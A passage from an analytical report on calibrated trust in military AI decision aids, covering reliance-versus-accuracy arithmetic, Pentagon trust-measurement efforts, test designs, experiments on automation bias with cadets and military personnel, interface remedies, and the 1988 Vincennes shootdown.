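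Testers can avoid the problem by reporting each condition separately or by averaging the absolute gaps, which gives about 17 points here. But they have to know which conditions matter. If the third condition were woodland and nobody had recorded the terrain, the data would show a single group of cases with reliability and reliance both at 75%.

### Why reliance should not simply match performance

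Reporting by condition rescues the Pentagon's definition, that reliance should match performance, from the problem of averages. It does not rescue it from another one. Suppose an operator uses an 80% accurate system in a task with two possible answers and cannot tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. If she always follows it, she is right 80% of the time. If she follows it 80% of the time, as the definition seems to require, she is right when she follows a right output or rejects a wrong one:

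0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Matching costs her 12 points. This is Analyst D's result, and his reliance matched the system's performance exactly.

If the system's accuracy is p and an operator follows it blindly at rate f, she is right with probability (1 − p) + f(2p − 1). When p is above one half, this probability rises with f, so she does best by following the system every time. Following it only as often as it is right is a mistake psychologists call probability matching. In the three conditions above, an operator who did this would score 90.5%, 68% and 50%, an average of 69.5%, against 75% for one who accepted everything.

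An operator who could recognise every correct output would follow all of those and reject the rest, so her reliance rate would equal the system's accuracy, as the definition requires. Operators who can't do this get worse results if they try to match their reliance rate to the system's accuracy.

A better standard has to include the operator's own accuracy. Suppose the alternative to following the system is doing the task herself, and she has no other information to guide the choice. She should then follow an 80% accurate system if she is 70% accurate, but ignore it if she is 90% accurate.

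An analyst usually has other information to go on. Suppose that half the images are clear and half are blurred, and the system is right on 80% of each. Working alone, the analyst is right on 90% of the clear images and 50% of the blurred ones, or 70% overall, which is worse than the system. If she uses her own answers on the clear images and the system's on the blurred ones, she is right 85% of the time. Her final answers then agree with the system's on every blurred image and, if their errors are independent, on 74% of the clear ones. Her reliance rate is therefore 87%, which is higher than the system's 80% accuracy even though she has used the information well.

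The third requirement is knowing how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong label does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the analyst should accept a label only when the chance that it is right exceeds k / (k + 1). When a mistaken nomination for a strike does nine times as much harm as a missed target, the threshold is 90%. An analyst with an 80% accurate classifier should then accept no label without further evidence, and should treat each one as a reason to look for it. A crew defending a ship might reverse the ratio, which lowers the threshold to 10% and justifies accepting every warning from an equally accurate system, so following the system 80% of the time would be wrong in both cases.

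Testers can therefore compare an operator's results with the best possible results given the same information and the same weighting of errors. In the example of clear and blurred images, always following the system scores 80% and the best policy scores 85%, so an analyst who scores 82% has achieved two-fifths of the possible improvement. To calculate this, testers need trials without the system and a decision from the commander about how much worse one type of error is than the other, neither of which a trust questionnaire provides.

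ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon and the US intelligence community asked industry for an evaluation system that would assess, among other things, whether people and machines together get better mission results than either alone.

### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

The Pentagon has tried to develop routine ways for testers to measure calibrated trust. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute leads the Pentagon's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), founded in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* put the center's initial funding at about $20 million. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, said that the money would last through fiscal year 2024 and that she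 hoped to sustain the work in the 2025 budget. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, from April 2024, stated that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems.

The armament studies are the center's most detailed public work. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. In a tabletop exercise, 13 played two attacks, first without robots and then with the armed drones and four-legged robots that planners expected for 2030 and 2040. Ten watched drone demonstrations, 26 fought in a virtual environment, 18 took part in three weeks of force-on-force exercises, and 23 joined an event that linked new sensors and weapons over one network. At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers used a drone that dropped training rounds and six used an armed robot.

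The researchers spent a month with the soldiers at the force-on-force exercises. They attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, clipped body cameras to operators, and filmed the planning, the fighting and the reviews afterwards. Soldiers there filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training and after missions at two levels of command. The live-fire event came closest to an experiment on calibration, because the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups, each with a different level of drone performance. The event ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a round of practice.

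Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire with help from experienced soldiers at West Point. It asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, on data from 67 soldiers across three events.

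The questions fell into four groups. One was about following the mission plan, another about the danger or negligence of the device, and a third about how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were positive about trust but conflicted with the rest of the model. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

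This result is useful because it shows that questions can sound right to soldiers and still fail as a scale. The paper doesn't report whether soldiers' trust or reliance matched what the weapons could do. The researchers measured reliance in the virtual environment but had not yet published the figures. They were still processing the recordings and said that future funding would support a full interpretation.

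In April 2025, the center published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice. According to the research notes *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), it recommends how to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models, emphasizing both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust.

The center's current status is unclear. In *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, Sablon (2025) listed it among the efforts her office was setting up, supporting and expanding "as funding allows". Neither the Pentagon nor Carnegie Mellon appears to have announced since then whether the funding continued.

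Related offices are short of people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, found that CDAO faced workforce and collaboration problems in putting the department's responsible-AI policy into practice. The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, a news summary of the audit, reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and that officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. These shortages leave fewer people to turn the center's methods into routine tests, though they do not prove that the center has stalled.

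### Tracking trust during use

A test before fielding measures an operator's reliance at one moment, but both the operator and the software will change. CDAO's request to industry therefore also included continuous monitoring of operational users' trust.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a working version of such a monitor for a civilian chatbot. The software keeps running estimates of the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness, each between 0 and 1. It reports overtrust when trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, and undertrust when trust falls below trustworthiness by more than that threshold. In either case, it warns the user and prompts the chatbot, for example to explain or correct its answer.

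The estimate of the user's trust depends mostly on whether she accepts or rejects answers, which carries about 85% of the weight. Her own ratings carry the rest. The estimate of trustworthiness depends on a human observer, who marks events as good or bad and grades their severity. The software divides each event's weight between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", combines the events, and counts half of the undecided share as trustworthy. Under these rules, a single failure of the greatest severity, with no other evidence, would give an estimate of about 0.28.

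Ding and colleagues logged 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law. The monitor detected changes in trust, but its design failed in three ways. Its estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the task at hand. Its thresholds were stricter for riskier situations, but its responses still did not match the level of risk. It also responded to overtrust with explanations, although corrections had narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases where they occurred.

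The researchers trace the first two failures to the decision to reduce everything to two numbers and compare them. They recommend that the next version work directly with the evidence. The Pentagon's definition of calibrated trust rests on the same kind of comparison, so it also leaves out which outputs were wrong and whether the user noticed.

Monitoring reliance in military work would also be difficult because nobody knows whether a label is right when the analyst decides whether to accept it. The software can log that an analyst accepted 85% of labels last month, taking 20 seconds on each, and now accepts 98%, taking four seconds. That gives a supervisor good reason to look, but it shows only that she accepts labels more readily. Nobody can tell what share of wrong labels she catches until someone establishes the true answers.

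Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A targeting cell could do something similar with recorded cases in a separate training queue. Planting false labels among live nominations would be reckless, since one that goes unnoticed might lead to a strike.

Two proposals from 2025 concern the system's trustworthiness rather than the operator's behaviour. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) grades how well developers have established and communicated a system's trustworthiness. It uses four levels on each of five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A high grade for performance means that people know how well the system works, even if it works badly. Only the top level requires measuring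 how well end users perform their own task with the system.

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes checklists about how a programme built its system, for example whether the requirements define what the system should do outside its safe limits. Testers can use the answers to decide what to examine more closely. The checklists could also help an analyst decide how much to trust a classifier, but they would not measure how much she actually trusts it.

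### When a test orders crews to use the system

CDAO pointed out in its 2024 framework that crews are usually ordered to use the system during tests, so testers never see whether they would have chosen to rely on it. The order is needed because a system left switched off would produce no data. But a crew that accepts the system under orders is showing obedience, which a monitor like the one Ding and colleagues built would record as trust.

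Compulsory use can also give a false picture of the system's value. Suppose a crew works in three equally common conditions and can identify vehicles in each with either a new classifier or the crew's older method.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method only | 85% | 75% | 70% | 76.7% |
| Classifier always, under orders | 95% | 80% | 50% | 75.0% |
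| Classifier in 75% of cases in every condition | 92.5% | 78.8% | 55% | 75.4% |
| Classifier in conditions 1 and 2 only | 95% | 80% | 70% | 81.7% |

A crew that knows when not to use the classifier does five points better than with the older method alone, while a crew that uses it at the same rate everywhere does about one point worse. A test with compulsory use would make the classifier look slightly worse than the older method. Only a test that lets crews choose when to use the classifier can show which kind of crew the unit has.

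To let crews choose again whether to use the system, testers can divide the trials into three parts. In the first, crews work without the system, so testers can measure the crews' own accuracy. In the second, crews must use it, so testers get enough data on its performance. In the third, crews decide case by case whether to use it, and testers judge them on the mission result, not on how often they used the system. Testers should vary the order of the parts between crews so that practice and fatigue do not distort the comparison.

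The third part works only if crews can realistically do the task without the classifier. They need the older equipment, training on it and enough time to use it and still meet the deadline. Their commanders have to make clear that declining the system carries no penalty. Conditions must also vary enough to give crews reason to use the classifier on some occasions and the older equipment on others.

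When crews decline to use the system, it can still run with its output hidden from them. Testers can then compare that output with the truth and count how often crews were right to decline. This design requires more trials, and some programme managers will dislike paying for sessions in which crews may ignore their product. A cheaper version would order crews to use the system but let them reject any output without asking permission. Testers could then measure how often crews reject wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, but not whether crews would have chosen to switch the system on.

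## What experiments have found about military reliance on AI advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took a test that recorded how often they gave in to wrong advice from an AI and how often they passed up correct advice. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had taken the same test in a 2022 survey. Everyone in both groups had been to university, and nearly all were 25 or younger.

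### The West Point experiment

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wingtips and its tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most first answers, they received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong under either description.

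The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check it against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not take correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. Its rates are about twice as high as the unadjusted rates, which also count trials where the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. If the AI was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 trials, their 20 mistakes in those 258 trials give a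 rate of 7.8%, close to the model's 8.3%.

Even the higher rates leave out some errors, because they include only cadets who switched to the AI's wrong answer. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and kept her answer after the AI gave the same wrong one, she was not counted as having followed bad advice.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much weaker evidence, because they probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted that answer, but the 516 trials in the table are close to the expected total for all easy trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, which makes 1,180 trials, and AI advice should appear in four-ninths of those, or about 524. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to change her answer, yet she would count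 as rejecting correct advice.

The result changes under the assumption that first answers were right as often as in practice, which was 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public. Correct advice could then have fixed about 59 of the cadets' first answers, and it fixed about 29 of them, or half. It could have fixed about 382 of the public's and fixed about 78, or one in five. On that assumption, the cadets were better than the public at both taking good advice and resisting bad advice, whereas Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm. The assumption is crude, because participants had less time and a poorer view in the test than in practice. Even so, the 44% is not a sound estimate of how often future officers distrust a correct machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in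 one's first answer.

Cadets changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of cases) than when they heard that it was still in testing (4.6%). The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, so the gap between the cadets' two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

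Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the description as a sign of good calibration, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew. But the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one, so the result also means that an unsupported claim of thorough testing can nearly double how often future officers change their minds.

### Whether training explains the cadets' results

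Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Every West Point cadet receives the training, so the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison.

The two groups also differed in other ways. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, since there were only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias in the public may have been reasonable. The regression adjusts for practice scores and finds that they had no significant effect, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a coarse measure of skill.

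The cadets were 72% male and attended a US academy, while the public sample was 43% male and came from countries including China, Russia and Japan. The surveys were also three years apart, and people became much more familiar with AI in between. This may have changed their opinions of AI advice, which affect the second answer. Kahn and colleagues argue that the change in familiarity matters little because identifying an aircraft from its shape requires no knowledge of technology, but that reasoning applies only to the first answer. The course director invited 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, but fewer than half completed the survey.

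In the regression, neither AI background nor attitudes towards AI had a significant effect on errors. If knowledge of AI were protecting the cadets, people who knew more about it should have made fewer errors within each group too. The two groups' average scores for trust in AI were also almost the same, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, although their behaviour differed greatly. Their answers to individual questions did differ. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. The cadets may have checked the picture again because they doubted that AI was more accurate than humans, rather than because they knew more about AI.

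The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

The cadets are also not yet operators. Most will become junior officers, while enlisted specialists and more experienced officers do much of the work of checking imagery and nominating targets. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and members of other services.

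### The survey of 9,000 people

The public sample comes from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024 after circulating as a preprint. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft test to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. The results roughly followed that pattern. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most.

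The decline at the upper end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both questions about AI correctly. The curve also shows how often people switched, whether or not switching was a mistake. Since half of the advice was correct, people who switched less avoided some errors but also missed some corrections.

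Another result suggests that knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at switches between right and wrong answers among people who had done badly in practice. About half of the switches by people with little AI background were from wrong to right, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. In signal detection terms, the second group discriminated better between good and bad advice.

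Self-confidence also affected how much people relied on advice. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers in response to AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who identified none. This is sensible as long as people judge their own ability correctly. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier work in which people blamed themselves for an AI's mistakes and then depended on it even more.

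As at West Point, people in the full sample switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested. But the description made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below average. A test report may therefore do little to persuade operators who are already wary of AI.

### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment conducted in October 2023 with more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology, which varied randomly in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of human control, civilian deaths and regulation. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the ratings when many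 features change at once.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower with the most deaths than with the fewest, nearly three times the difference between the highest and lowest precision. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Lushenko notes that a 2025 study of senior British officers found that they weigh broadly similar considerations.

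These ratings reflect officers' values and do not measure their behavior. Officers knew from the scenarios how many civilians had died and how much the technology had helped the mission, but an analyst deciding whether to accept a label knows neither. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve technologies they do not trust and called this a serious problem. An officer who approves a system despite her doubts may then require her subordinates to rely on it.

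### Experiments closer to the use of force

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment with 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. The cadets aimed and fired with a mouse, and their orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some of the clips had labels like those of an image classifier, and these labels could be right or wrong. The other clips had no labels.

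The cadets' accuracy did not differ significantly whether the labels were right, wrong or absent. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. With 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

The cadets sometimes misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the paper's model is a standard logit (a common model for choices between two options), its coefficients imply that in the sharper footage cadets chose correctly about 93% of the time when the object was a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Accurate labels did not noticeably help. If the cadets ignored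 correct labels in those clips, their undertrust led them to shoot people who posed no threat.

The largest recent experimental study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, also found aversion to AI advice. It appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI decision support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation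 bias.

Legal scholars often claim that people rubber-stamp AI targeting recommendations, and Shereshevsky argues that repetition risks turning this claim into conventional wisdom without evidence. The experiment is a good reason to stop assuming the claim is true, but it does not show that it is false, because comparing an AI source with a human one shows only which source people prefer. Participants could prefer human officers and still approve too many of the strikes that either source recommends. Greater caution towards the AI is a mistake only if its recommendations deserved approval. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

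The experiments in Australia, in Israel and at West Point give little support to the idea that military personnel simply do what a machine tells them. But they used short, unfamiliar tasks, and none followed operators through months of work with a system that is nearly always right.

### Training

Training should improve reliance by teaching operators where a system fails and how people in general misjudge machines. Christianson and colleagues recommend teaching both and evaluating operators continuously, as is done with aircrew. They also want units to use a new AI system in training before certifying it fully for operations. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and they propose using design and procedures as well as training to prevent it.

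Seeing an automated aid fail seems to help people calibrate their trust in it. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had not. A military unit could train its operators with recorded images that its classifier got wrong.

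*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an experiment on simulated urban search and rescue in which people and a robot learned from each other in structured exercises. People came to understand the robot better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

Training can backfire. A short introduction to AI may give people enough confidence to follow its advice but too little knowledge to question it, as the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests. That curve compares different people, so it cannot show how a course would change any one person. A general warning can make people trust AI too little. This may have happened in Australia, where cadets who had heard that labels could be wrong seem to have ignored the correct ones too. A warning about a particular condition, such as vehicles under canvas, gives operators a reason to check some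 labels more carefully than others.

The third danger is that people take more risks once they feel safer, which psychologists call behavioural adaptation. Christianson and colleagues note that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and followed more closely than other drivers. An analyst who has passed a course on automation bias may likewise feel protected and check the AI's advice less. Christianson and colleagues recommend telling operators about this tendency too, because road-safety research suggests that people can correct it once they notice it.

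Researchers could find out whether West Point's training works by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course before or after the aircraft test. They would then be comparing similar people in the same year, unlike in the comparison with the public.

### Displaying confidence

An operator who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time has no basis for accepting one label and rejecting another. A confidence score for each label should let her focus on the doubtful ones.

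In a study published in 2006, the human-factors researchers John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly a motion simulator with a neural network, a type of machine-learning model, that helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half also saw its current confidence. Those who saw the current confidence had fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the system's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Pilots can make that correction because they see within seconds that the aircraft is not recovering, but an analyst who nominates a truck as a target gets no such signal.

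In other tasks, better-calibrated trust has not led to better decisions. In a 2020 study, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Confidence scores led participants to follow the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but their final accuracy did not improve. When the AI was unsure, participants usually had no better information. For the same reason, a low confidence score on a blurred truck is useful only if the analyst can call up another source or decline to nominate it. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant average benefit from showing confidence.

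A confidence display misleads users when the confidence it shows is wrong. The descriptions in the West Point experiment worked like a crude confidence display with two settings unrelated to accuracy, and cadets relied nearly twice as much on the adviser with the better description. A classifier that reports 0.95 confidence on jungle scenes, despite having no such scenes in its training data, could mislead analysts in the same way, especially those who had learned to trust the score.

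### Explanations

An explanation should help an operator check a recommendation by showing the evidence behind it. If the classifier labels the truck hostile and the explanation points to a tube on the flatbed, the analyst can look for the tube.

In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information eliminated their preference for strikes recommended by human officers over those recommended by the AI. According to the abstract, explanatory features also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. These findings are encouraging for anyone worried about aversion to AI advice, but removing a preference for human sources does not necessarily help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Testing whether it does requires recommendations that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

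Gagan Bansal and colleagues made that comparison in 2021 and found less favourable results. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers whether or not they were correct, which in signal detection terms means they shifted the cut-off without improving discrimination. Similarly, an analyst who reads an AI's explanation that there is a tube on the flatbed may be more inclined to mistake a roll of carpet for one.

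A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the designs most effective against automation bias make users engage critically with outputs and verify them independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Feedback may also matter, as it seemed to in the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined.

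For targeting, this favours explanations that point the operator to evidence they can inspect, such as the frame, the radar track or the intercepted call. A fluent paragraph from a language model about why a truck is probably hostile gives the operator more to read without adding any evidence they can check.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who must answer before seeing the AI's advice has to look at the evidence, and the software can then alert her if the two answers differ. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design in 2021, along with others that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs interrupt the habit of accepting an answer immediately. In an experiment with 199 people, they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that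 reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Analysts who choose their own interface may therefore pick the one that does least to reduce their reliance on wrong advice.

Committing first can also make people too attached to their answers. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer than the others, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. In targeting, a rule that sends every disagreement with the AI to another analyst would guard against skipped second opinions.

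In the aircraft experiments at West Point and in the nine-country survey, every participant answered before receiving advice, so the tests already included one of the remedies. Error rates could well be higher than these experiments found for an analyst whose screen shows a yellow box around a truck before she has noticed it. Asking her to judge first would not be practical if the software has searched hours of video that she has never seen. It might work instead to show her some of the frames the software selected, without a box or label, and ask what she sees.

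### Time pressure

The aircraft experiments provide some evidence about time pressure. In the harder rounds, participants had less time and a poorer view of the aircraft. Across the nine countries, they changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in these rounds, and after human advice about 4 points more often. Difficulty made people rely more on advice from either source, with no sign that they deferred especially to AI. Because the researchers changed the time and the view together, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from time pressure.

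Relying more on advice under time pressure can be reasonable, because haste can make an analyst's own judgement less accurate. But she may also lack the time to notice the conditions in which the classifier fails, and so follow it more in those cases as well.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, studied workload in a task closer to military practice. Twenty-eight people, 11 of whom had served in the armed forces, directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The software suggested flight paths, and every three minutes the suggestions switched between good and poor without warning. A poor path might take a drone through smoke or outside the search area. Participants could inspect each path before accepting it, or save time by letting the software pick one at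 random, without looking at it.

Participants did significantly worse at the rescue task when supervising eight drones instead of four. The search area also nearly doubled, so the result does not isolate the effect of divided attention, and it does not show that people relied on the advice less wisely. Participants who reported high trust also showed more trusting behaviour. Previous drone experience made no significant difference to results, but only five participants had any. The design is more useful than these results because testers could use it to measure how quickly operators notice that a system has begun to fail and whether a heavier workload delays them.

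The remedies also take time. A reviewer in the earlier example had 1.4 minutes for each nomination, and reading an explanation, weighing a score and recording a first judgement would each use some of it. Experiments that let people work at their own pace cannot show which of these steps an analyst would drop first when short of time.

### From the laboratory to combat

Several findings probably apply outside the experiments, because they concern how people use advice in general. People rely more on an adviser when the task is hard or they doubt their own ability, and at least some rely more when they hear that the adviser is well tested. The same group can show both overreliance and aversion, and a measure that reduces one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. A unit can reasonably base its training and displays on these assumptions and then check the results.

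The error rates themselves do not carry over to field use, partly because the advice at West Point was wrong half the time, and a commander would be unlikely to field a classifier that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Cadets who worked for weeks with a 98% accurate adviser might follow its rare mistakes far more often than 8% of the time.

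Real stakes could make military personnel rely on AI either more or less than they did in these experiments, where no one died if a cadet misidentified an aircraft. The Israeli results suggest that people become warier of AI when a strike would cause more harm, even in an imagined case. But repetition may erode that caution, as it did for the artillery targeter who found himself repeatedly clicking "accept". The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for such a habit to form.

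Combat also adds organisational pressures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors stem from senior leaders rather than from operator bias. They suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams. A cadet alone at a computer has no commander waiting for the next target, no colleague who has already approved it, and no enemy trying to make the system fail.

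For the break-even formula, a planner should therefore use the catch rate of the unit's own analysts, measured with their own system on recorded cases at the pace they will have to keep up in war. Using the West Point rate, with only 8% of wrong labels accepted, would assume that the analysts see a clear picture, form their own view first and work with a machine that is wrong half the time.

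## What past incidents show about misplaced trust

Experiments can change one condition at a time, but in combat, time pressure, fear, poor displays and bad information act together. Investigations of real incidents provide the best evidence of their combined effect. Official reviews cover two sets of shootdowns, in 1988 and 2003, by air-defence systems built before modern machine learning. Public information about AI-enabled systems in Gaza and Iran comes mostly from anonymous soldiers and officials, so it deserves less confidence.

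### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and guides missiles to them. Aegis also recorded its data on tape, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare what the system showed, second by second, with what the crew remembered. Their findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

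The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off at Bandar Abbas until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. They also show a single identification signal, Mode III code 6760. Aircraft transmit such signals in reply to radar queries. Both airliners and military aircraft can use Mode III, so the signal was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one.

The investigation does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. In his endorsement of the report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement. An operator gave the track its first label, "unknown – assumed enemy", under standing guidance for aircraft coming from Iran. The recorded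 data did point away from an attack, however, and Fogarty concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots was throwing books and equipment off the desks. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. Rogers also had in mind the frigate Stark, which had lost 37 sailors the year before when it failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet.

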